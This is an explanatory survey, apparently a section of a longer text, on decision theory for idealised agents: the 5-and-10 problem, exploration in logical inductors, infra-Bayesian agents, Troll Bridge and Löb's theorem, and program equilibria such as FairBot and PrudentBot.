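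Eisenstat added that the example is only an illustration. The cases that matter are those in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. An oracle isn't much of a guide to those cases. More computing power lets an agent prove more, but the agent may also face harder problems, so there may always be some actions whose results it can only estimate.

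### Exploration when the agent is predictable

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action that the inductor assigns a probability below some small ε, much as the chicken rule makes an agent take any action it can prove it won't take.

Let ε be 1 percent. If the price of "the agent takes the $10" fell below 1 cent, the agent would take the $10 and anyone holding shares in that sentence would profit. The price therefore stays near 1 cent, and efficient traders can't tell in advance on which days the agent will explore. On those days the wealthy trader loses money on its false bets, and eventually it runs out. The agent then takes the $10 about 99 percent of the time.

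As with the exploring agents discussed earlier, one of these trials could be disastrous. Garrabrant considers it a more serious problem that an action taken to explore may have different results from the same action taken for its expected value, particularly if someone is predicting the agent.

Suppose the agent still gets 5 or 10 points for its choice, plus 100 points multiplied by the probability that its own inductor assigned to its taking the 5. This is similar to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second one containing $1,000. With 1 percent exploration, the payoffs are:

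| Agent's choice | Inductor gives the 5 a 99% chance | Inductor gives the 5 a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 104 | 6 |
| Takes the 10 | 109 | 11 |

An agent that usually took the 5 would get about 104 points a day. But when it explored by taking the 10, it would get 109, because the inductor hadn't predicted the change. The agent would learn that the 10 is better and switch to it. The inductor would then learn to expect the 10, and the agent would end up with about 11 points a day. Taking the 5 to explore would then give only 6 points, so the agent would never switch back. Exploring less often wouldn't help, because the inductor still couldn't predict when the agent would explore.

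The failure depends on how powerful the predictor is. If the predictor could foresee exploration, the agent would get about 105 points whenever it tried the 5 and about 10 whenever it tried the 10, so it would learn to take the 5.

Something similar happens without logical induction. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about ordinary reinforcement learners that estimate a value for each action. When rewards depend on the agent's policy, such learners can converge only to policies that are still optimal once the environment adapts to them. In both columns of the table, the 10 is worth 5 points more than the 5, so always taking the 10 is the only such policy. The failure under prediction doesn't require traders or uncertainty about mathematics, so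 it passes the second-setting test.

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even when the predictor is very powerful. Each day the agent learns a random bit that the predictor doesn't have access to. If the bit is 1, the agent gets up to 100 extra points, depending on the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, which averages 57.5 points. But an agent that already knows the bit is 0 gains nothing from being expected to take the 5, so it takes the 10 and averages only 10 points.

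Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets, where a person can benefit from behaving the same way whether or not they have something to hide. A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by choosing its policy before learning the bit. A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its beliefs about mathematics change as it computes.

### Testing claims by acting on them

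Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, assign no payoff to options the agent doesn't take. One reason is that an agent may face a choice where the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 if it chooses the second. No agent could know the value of both options and always take the better one, because whichever it takes, the other pays more.

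Their agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and tries to maximize only the current reward. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. To count as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, it must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended option. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

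In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that always took the $5 could not estimate its reward at more than 0.5 on average. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts a higher reward, so the agent has to test it. The prediction is correct every time, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The opposite claim, that the $10 pays nothing, has no effect on the agent, and neither would Garrabrant's wealthy trader, because a hypothesis matters only when it predicts a higher reward than the agent already expects.

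Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so one that has lost all its wealth eventually gets another chance.

As with logical inductors, "eventually" can mean a long time. In one of the paper's examples, the hypothesis in place i on the list gets an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose a hypothesis recommending the $5 is first on the list, one recommending the $10 is tenth, and no others interfere. The tenth hypothesis needs more than 0.5 to win an auction, and its allowances take about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to add up to that. After a single win it has enough wealth to bid 1, and the agent takes the $10 from then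 on. The order of the list affects only the waiting time, not the final outcome.

The promises are necessary because biased tests could mislead an agent that only compared average rewards. Suppose the options are sometimes 0.2 and 0.4, sometimes 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number. A worse policy takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy only on the low numbers and the second only on the high ones, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6. With promises, the first policy offers 0.9 in the rounds with high numbers, so the agent has to test it there.

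This agent also solves Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable, because taking only the closed box then pays $1 million every time, and the agent learns to do at least as well as any option with a guaranteed payoff that it can identify. The theorem doesn't cover Garrabrant's version, where the predictor may fail to foresee a test. In that version, an agent that usually takes the 10 gets only about 6 points when it unexpectedly tries the 5, so a hypothesis that predicts 104 points for the 5 fails when tested.

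Garrabrant finds it unsatisfactory to require an agent to randomize, and so do Oesterheld and colleagues. A common reason for randomizing is to minimize regret, the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret leads to the lowest possible reward. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, then option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 gives p/4 more. Always taking option 1 results in a reward of 3/4 and a regret of 1/4, while always taking option 2 results in no regret but a reward of only 1/4.

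The agent can still lose reward by experimenting. If a hypothesis predicts a high reward for a dangerous action, the agent may have to take that action to test the prediction. In the auction, hypotheses receive only about 24 units of allowance in total over a million rounds, which limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards. This limit does not protect the agent if one action can ruin all later decisions, because the agent considers only the current reward.

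### Assuming the worst about untested actions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is more cautious. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, describes it as a theory for agents whose environment may lie outside the possibilities they can consider, or may simulate what they will do. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed expected value, following the worst-case rule described earlier for missing probability.

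This rule can leave the agent stuck in the 5-and-10 problem even without a wealthy trader. Suppose the agent knows that taking the $5 gives a utility of 0.5, but has two hypotheses about the $10, one on which it gives 1 and one on which it gives 0, and assigns no probability to either. The worst case for the $10 is 0, so the agent takes the $5. Trying the $10 even once would also lower its guaranteed total, so it never finds out what the $10 gives. If it had assigned ordinary probabilities to the two hypotheses, it might have considered the test worthwhile.

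All these agents learn what an action does by taking it or by reasoning from what they already know, but they differ in how they value an action before they have such evidence. Garrabrant's agent relies on whichever traders have the most money, the auction goes by the highest promise not yet ruled out, and the infra-Bayesian rule uses the worst case. Whether an agent keeps taking the $5 therefore depends on its design. All of them still need evidence about untaken actions, and all have difficulty getting it by experiment when a predictor treats experiments differently from ordinary choices.

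Infra-Bayesian agents have an advantage in problems with predictors because they evaluate whole policies. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. In their experiments, it had lower worst-case regret than standard learners when some uncertainty had no probabilities attached, and it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. Its designers gave it a world model that specified its type of environment, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could discover from experience that something is predicting it.

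## Troll Bridge: one decision problem, several kinds of agent

Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture about proof length has become a standard problem for testing how agents reason about actions they don't take. Demski retells it as a story in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or stay where it is, for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the only bad reason is faulty logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the bridge is safe.

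In simplified form, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves X and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA then proves both that crossing pays 10 and that it pays −10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can also verify that the agent's search succeeds, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
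4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □X → X.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays. Demski's original proof applied Löb's theorem inside a temporary assumption, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out that this step isn't valid in general. Making the assumptions in the order above avoids the problem.

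Demski objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would make the bridge explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the refusal itself, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent and so can't know that the bridge is safe.

Some readers thought the agent was perfectly sane. It would cross only after proving that crossing was safe. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion.

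Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move, reasoning that only bad players endanger their queen and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate. In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a player with independent evidence of playing badly should be careful. But he thinks it is crazy to reject a move as bad only because making it would show that the player is bad. He was less sure that the proof-based agent makes this mistake, because it has a separate reason to stay. It never takes a risk it can't rule out. An agent that weighs risks doesn't have that reason.

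### Agents that weigh risks

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes. It takes the action with the higher expected payoff and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. It also has a chicken rule for actions to which it assigns probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

Nearly the same proof works. If PA proves that crossing yields −10, the agent's expected payoff for crossing is −10, which is less than 0. If it crosses anyway, it must be following the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays.

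The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose the explosion costs only 0.000001 and the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its logic is inconsistent. By an ordinary calculation, the expected value of crossing is about 9.9. The agent still refuses to cross because it is certain that it would lose 0.000001 if it did.

Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In that example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. An evidential agent is supposed to refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Similarly, crossing the bridge would be evidence of faulty logic. Demski finds the usual smoking example badly constructed and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

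The agent described so far knows every consequence of PA's axioms, which no real agent does. Demski says the argument still works if the agent accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem applies to everything PA can prove, while a real agent finds only finitely many proofs. Demski replied that the bounded form of the theorem covers such agents but needs extra assumptions, because a limited search may miss the relevant proof.

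An agent can't escape the problem by crossing now and then to see what happens. An exploring agent, like one following the chicken rule, crosses for a reason other than expecting a good outcome, so Demski lets the troll punish exploratory crossings too. If the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10, it could cross only to explore or because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge in either case. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then find that proof.

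*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, which Demski posted in 2017, sketches an argument that a logical inductor also fails, using a version of the problem in which staying is worth 5, crossing safely 10 and an explosion 0. An agent whose early beliefs favour crossing may cross for a long time, getting 10 each time. Eventually it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing except when exploring, even though none of its ordinary crossings has ever caused an explosion.

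The same essay proposes that an agent choose its policy with an inductor run for only a short time, such as log n days for the nth decision. This helps with several problems involving predictors, but here it only delays the failure. If the inductor finds the proof on day 50 and the logarithm is to base 2, the agent starts refusing to cross at about decision 10¹⁵ (2⁵⁰).

An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, so the troll can punish it only for crossing to explore. If the learner starts by believing that crossing is bad, it crosses only to explore, the bridge explodes every time, and it never learns that crossing can be safe. If it starts by believing that crossing is good, it crosses safely from the beginning and keeps crossing.

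The learner's success therefore depends on its prior, so Demski doesn't count this case as a true Troll Bridge. He requires that the agent refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, and that it could cross safely if it tried. A harsher troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent already had a record of successful crossings. Every learner would then fail, but not through bad reasoning, because none could ever get such a record.

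### A limit on trades

When Demski posted the argument about logical inductors, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. He suggested a trader that starts with 90 percent of the market's wealth and wants the agent to cross. Demski answered that if a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, that trader would lose all its wealth immediately after the proof. He was less sure about inductors whose prices rise quickly, but not instantly, after a proof.

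The original construction has a loophole that probably produces the same failure. Each trader has a budget that limits how much it can lose in any world the published theorems allow. Once a sentence is a theorem, buying its shares for less than $1 can't lose money in any such world, so the budget no longer limits the purchase. A trader can wait for a proof that crossing causes an explosion, then order the largest number of shares it can write down. No amount of money on the other side can match this order, so the market's prices reflect the proof and the agent doesn't cross.

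A variant of logical induction closes the loophole by limiting the number of shares as well as the possible loss. A trader with $100 can buy or sell at most 100 shares at a time, even when it can't lose money. The limit rises or falls with the trader's worst-case gains and losses.

Suppose the utility is 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely and 0 for an explosion. The designer adds a wealthy trader, the *enforcer*, that bets on crossing going well, with its bets void if the agent stays. The enforcer starts buying when the price falls below 51 cents and will spend all its money to keep the price from falling below 50.5 cents. It begins only after the market's value for staying has settled very near 0.5, so crossing always looks better and the agent crosses. Anyone who sells to the enforcer at 51 cents loses 49 cents a share on every safe crossing and profits only on the rare exploratory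 ones.

If a proof of the explosion appeared, the other traders couldn't buy enough shares to change the agent's mind. The agent would cross for its expected payoff, and the troll wouldn't blow up the bridge. The argument for □X → X therefore fails, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. As long as PA proves only true statements, no such proof ever appears.

This variant isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader that makes rapidly growing bets on proved sentences can exploit the small gaps between their prices and $1. But its designer reports that every desirable property in the original paper still holds, because the traders used to prove those properties need only small trades. The case for crossing is less complete. It assumes that news of safe crossings doesn't arrive systematically later than news of explosions, and it relies on a conjecture that, given a large enough head start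 and favourable odds, the enforcer will almost certainly stay richer than its opponents.

If the conjecture holds, the prediction that an agent using logical induction will eventually refuse to cross fails the encoding test, because it depends on the original budget rule. Nobody chose that rule to express a view about agents, and the properties that made logical induction attractive hold under either rule. Proof-based agents and agents that become certain of whatever they prove still refuse to cross, because their definitions include the step from "provable" to "believed".

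The share limit also doesn't guarantee that the agent crosses. Suppose the designer gives the same wealth to a trader that bets against crossing. The agent then crosses only to explore, the troll blows up the bridge each time, and the trader's bets pay off. As in the 5-and-10 problem, the outcome depends on which trader starts with the wealth.

Demski finds solutions of this kind interesting but unprincipled. Tightening the connection between proof and belief improves the agent's beliefs, because it removes an easy way for others to take the agent's money, but here it makes the agent's decisions much worse. He paraphrases the advice these solutions give as "hang loose in this one case, would you?" One reply is that some looseness is unavoidable, because a physical machine can never be certain that it will follow its own rules exactly.

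### A troll for every agent

Armstrong objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. The agent above stays by default. If it crossed by default, its crossing would not imply that PA had proved anything, and the derivation would fail at line 2.

Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on a default action that nobody knows how to set in advance. He also proposed changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default. He expected the proof to work again, though he hadn't checked it in detail. Similarly, if the probabilistic agent crosses when the payoffs tie, the result can be restored by having the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses on a tie. Armstrong then suggested a more general agent and thought its default wouldn't matter. Demski found a version of the proof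 that covered this agent, and Armstrong agreed.

With a fixed troll, then, the agent's refusal fails the encoding test. Demski's reply supports the weaker claim that for each of these agents, one can design a troll that the agent will refuse to face. Such claims can be trivial. For example, one can build an environment that punishes AIXI's first action, but this is no evidence that AIXI reasons badly. A commenter showed that the claim about trolls can be trivial in a similar way. If "a bad reason" includes crossing when the agent can prove that crossing is bad, almost every agent fails, however it evaluates its actions.

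Demski rejects that definition because it assumes that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions, which is the point in dispute. He thinks the troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the agent's own decision theory would call bad. By this standard, the troll can fairly punish a proof-based agent for relying on an inconsistent proof system. But some defenders of proof-based agents told him that it makes sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as something its action controls, in which case the agent isn't making a mistake. Demski accepts that his case against these agents depends almost entirely on whether treating consistency this way makes sense.

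He doesn't expect such situations to be common. The examples he thinks of involve alien superintelligences trolling an AI that humans built, which he says isn't high on his list of concerns. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals.

Demski traces the failures to the chicken rule and its relatives, including exploration. The agent can't just drop these rules, because spurious counterfactuals would return, and those are much more common than trolls. Jessica Taylor, another decision theory researcher, has argued that there may be no fact about what a program would do if it gave a different output. In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, she concedes that this view probably requires a chicken rule and that Troll Bridge is therefore a problem for it.

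Taylor's earlier *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018) describes an agent that uses neither a chicken rule nor exploration. The agent asks an oracle which action has the better expected result, given that the agent takes it. The oracle's answers must be the limit of answers that are correct when every action has some small positive probability. In the 5-and-10 problem, any positive probability of taking the $10 is enough to reveal its value, so the agent takes it. Taylor left open whether some version of Troll Bridge would defeat this agent.

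### Counterfactual beliefs that need not follow proofs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski looks for an agent that crosses the bridge while still accepting every proof it finds. He separates two beliefs that the earlier agents treat as one. The agent's conditional belief, about what is true if it crosses, has to agree with any proof it finds. Demski argues that this requirement does not apply to its counterfactual belief, which is about what would happen if it crossed.

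The *subjective theory of counterfactuals* comes from Eisenstat, and Demski explains it by analogy with probability theory. The axioms of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together, but they don't specify what anyone should believe about the weather. Similarly, the theory gives no procedure for finding the correct counterfactual, and many different counterfactual beliefs can be rational. The basic requirement is that if someone believes A would happen if B did, and B happens, then A must happen too. An agent can therefore refute a counterfactual belief about an action by taking that action.

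Even if the agent had a proof that crossing pays −10, its counterfactual estimate for crossing could still be 10. It could then cross because it expected crossing to go well, which is a reason the troll accepts. As with the share limit, □X → X can't be proved, so the agent never finds such a proof. Its conditional estimate can therefore also be 10, matching its counterfactual estimate.

According to Demski, an agent's counterfactual beliefs have to match its conditional beliefs in situations it actually meets, because otherwise someone could make a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Demski lets the two kinds of belief differ in situations that are merely hypothetical.

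The basic requirement isn't enough to ensure this. Demski's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the first box holds $1, and the second holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box and is empty otherwise. Let p be the probability that the agent takes only the second box. An agent that believes its choice can't affect the contents values taking only the second box at 10p and taking both at 1 + 10p. If it takes only the second box, it gets $10 and concludes that taking both would have paid $11. If it takes both, it gets $1 and concludes that taking only the second would have paid nothing. Both conclusions are wrong, but the agent never observes the result of the choice it didn't make, so it may keep taking both boxes forever.

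The market could solve this by refunding bets on any action the agent doesn't take. Only bets about the agent's actual choice would then count, and a trader predicting $10 for one box and $1 for both would always win. But in a logical inductor, the usual way of building such bets makes their prices respond to proofs, which brings back Troll Bridge. Demski wants a contract whose price doesn't have to change because of a proof alone. A trader who relied on the Löbian proof would then profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded.

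When Demski wrote, nobody had worked out such a contract in detail, and he said he did not yet have a complete solution. Another hypothetical troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional beliefs differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't follow evidential decision theory, while evidential agents refuse to cross anyway. Since no agent could get across, refusing would no longer be a mistake.

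Demski doesn't claim that an agent is defective if it fails to accept proofs in the way Troll Bridge requires. He finds it plausible that learning agents will cope by discarding any hypothesis that does badly at the bridge. But he expects a highly capable learner to use logical reasoning internally, even if logic isn't part of its learning algorithm, which leaves open how that reasoning would avoid the Löbian proof.

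## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can help two programs cooperate when they can read each other's code. The same theorem made one agent take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill and kept others from crossing a safe bridge.

The setting is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Without access to the code, both players have reason to defect, so each ends up with 1.

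### Programs that look for their own copy

In the 1980s, game theorists found a simple program that changes this outcome. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A pair of programs with this property is called a *program equilibrium*.

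Cooperation based on equality fails the encoding test, because trivial differences in the code prevent it. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect. Caspar Oesterheld gives another example in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the AXRP podcast. One programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The programmers had the same idea, but their programs defect against each other.

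Looser comparisons of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words but defected.

### FairBot

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that reason about what the opponent's code does. Their *FairBot* cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. As long as everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

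Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft. This is harder to see, because each program needs a proof about the other before it cooperates, so one might expect both searches to fail. When Critch later asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

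Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves A, so PA proves □A → B. For the same reason, it proves □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately.
3. PA can combine these facts, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

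The two FairBots do not have to share a programming language or even a set of axioms. If one adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent, they still cooperate, because both accept any proof that uses only PA's axioms.

The outcome does depend on what the program tries to prove. For example, a program could defect if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program defect against each other, although it looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. Exchanging the two actions in the argument above shows that the copies prove that they both defect.

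This program, FairBot's mirror image, also loses to FairBot, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Their proof system treats the two action names symmetrically, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. FairBot and its mirror image therefore take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

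### Modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and compare it to a person with a cold going out and infecting friends to repay the virus for not mutating into something worse.

Their *PrudentBot* adds a second condition. It cooperates only if the opponent provably cooperates with it and provably defects against a program that always defects. The second proof may assume that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. PrudentBot needs this assumption to prove that FairBot meets the second condition, since FairBot defects against a defector only because PA doesn't prove the false statement that the defector cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

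Both programs are *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler agents. An algorithm can therefore use provability logic to determine how any two modal agents act against each other. Barasz and colleagues proved that modal agents treat two opponents alike whenever PA proves that those opponents always act alike. The equality-test program can treat such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent.

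There is no best modal agent, because if two modal agents ever behave differently towards a modal opponent, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but they have no formal criterion for excluding them. Trolls pose a similar problem, since for almost any agent, a designer can build an opponent that punishes it.

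### Proofs of limited length

Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, raised a more basic objection in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. He wrote that these agents "are not actually algorithms", because no program can decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable. A real program must eventually stop searching. Suppose FairBot searches only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. It can then show that a *short* proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate, but Löb's theorem requires this to hold for a proof of any length. Critch wondered whether only an infinite reasoner could contain such a complete model of itself, much as an infinite set can contain a part as large as the whole.

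He answered the question himself by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs with a bounded number of characters, published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Here □ₖp means "p has a proof of at most k characters", and p(k) is a statement about a program with limit k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy".

The theorem also depends on the cost of reasoning about proofs. Let E(n) be a number of characters that is always enough to prove that a given proof of n characters exists. The proof system must also be able to write the number k in about log k characters, as binary notation does. Then, for any computable function f that grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c:

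If the system proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold beyond which it proves p(k) for every k.

For FairBot, f(k) is k. The proof of the theorem uses a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays far below f(k). It also uses a sentence ψ(k) that means "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. The system can verify this in at most E(g(k)) characters.
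2. Combining this with ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) once k is large.
3. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is then true. The system has therefore proved that a short proof of ψ(k) implies p(k), which is just what ψ(k) means.
4. This argument covers all large k at once, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k the total is below g(k), so ψ(k) does have a short proof, and p(k) follows.

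Raising the limit k on proof length helps because k grows much faster than the length of the proof needed. The proof can refer to k in binary, which takes only 333 digits when k is 10¹⁰⁰, while a FairBot with that limit can use proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. Both FairBots defect if k is too small for any relevant proof to fit, and they cooperate once k passes a threshold.

Critch also proved that two different programs with different limits cooperate if both follow FairBot's rule and both limits are large enough. Each program must allow more characters for an opponent with longer code. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he concluded that infinite resources did not cause the strange behaviour. He suspects, without proof, that something similar could happen in neural networks designed for abstract reasoning.

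### Is the threshold an ordinary number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be correct but doubted that it applied to real programs. The axioms of PA describe the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of larger collections that contain "nonstandard" numbers, each greater than every ordinary number. A program reasoning from the axioms cannot determine which collection they describe. If Critch's threshold were nonstandard, two FairBots would have to search for longer than any actual computer could ever run.

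The objection seems to misplace the threshold. Critch's theorem is a statement made about the proof system from outside it, and its threshold is an ordinary number. A program that checks every text of up to k characters also examines only ordinary, finite proofs. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the threshold in that version is explicitly an ordinary natural number.

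The threshold may still be impractically large, since neither proof calculates it. Critch expected E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in real theorem-proving software. For their own proof system, Duclaux and colleagues proved only that E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the theorem, but the 16th power of log₂ k doesn't fall below k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The bound therefore can't establish cooperation at any limit a computer could exhaustively search, although the true value of E(n) may be much lower.

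FairBot passes the limit test, but there is no useful estimate of how large the limit must be. It is not known whether PrudentBot passes, because it needs a proof that another program's search fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search limit. According to Duclaux and colleagues, two PrudentBots that use the same large limit k for both conditions cooperate only if their proof system can prove, in about k characters, that it has no proof of a contradiction of about that length. Whether it can is an open problem. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for finite programs with the right parameters.

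### Simulating the opponent

A program could also find out what its opponent does by running it, but if both programs always do this, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without starting another, and the rest copy it. With ε = 0.1, the chain is 10 runs long on average, and the chance that it exceeds 50 runs is about 0.5 percent.

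To see whether an opponent could gain by defecting, suppose it cooperates with probability q.

- With ε = 0.1, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q.
- The opponent's payoff starts at 1. It rises by 3 if Oesterheld's program cooperates and falls by 1 if the opponent cooperates.
- The opponent therefore expects 1 + 3(0.1 + 0.9q) − q = 1.3 + 1.7q.

When ε is 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.3, one that cooperates half the time gets 2.15, and one that always cooperates gets 3. In general, the opponent's payoff rises with its probability of cooperating, q, at a rate of 2 − 3ε, so cooperation is the best reply as long as ε is below 2/3. Unlike FairBot, however, this program does worse against a constant defector than it would by defecting. It averages 0.9 when ε is 0.1, while defecting would give it 1.

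A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. The two programs cooperate for every positive ε in this range. If both set ε to 0, however, neither ever produces an answer, so the limit ε → 0 is singular.

This cooperation doesn't use Löb's theorem, so cooperation between programs that can read each other's code passes the second-setting test. The two approaches also work together. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that his program cooperates with FairBot. If FairBot cooperates, Oesterheld's program either copies it or cooperates by chance. PA can therefore show that if there is a proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates, both programs cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both do cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment, because Oesterheld's program occasionally cooperates with a defector.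 The table compares how the programs treat different opponents, with no limit on proof length.

| Program | Reworded copy of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Oesterheld's program, ε = 0.1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates 10 percent of the time |

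In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider simulation more practical than proof. They point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output, but one can still run it.

### Cooperation without certainty

Moving to agents that use probabilities removes the original argument for cooperation. Around 2016, MIRI's researchers shifted from proof-based agents to logical inductors and reflective oracles. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that the shift partly overcame the obstacle Löb's theorem poses to self-trust, but also lost the cooperation the theorem had made possible. Suppose two programs each predict the probability that the other will cooperate, then cooperate with that probability. Any shared probability is consistent, including 0, so nothing ensures that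 they cooperate.

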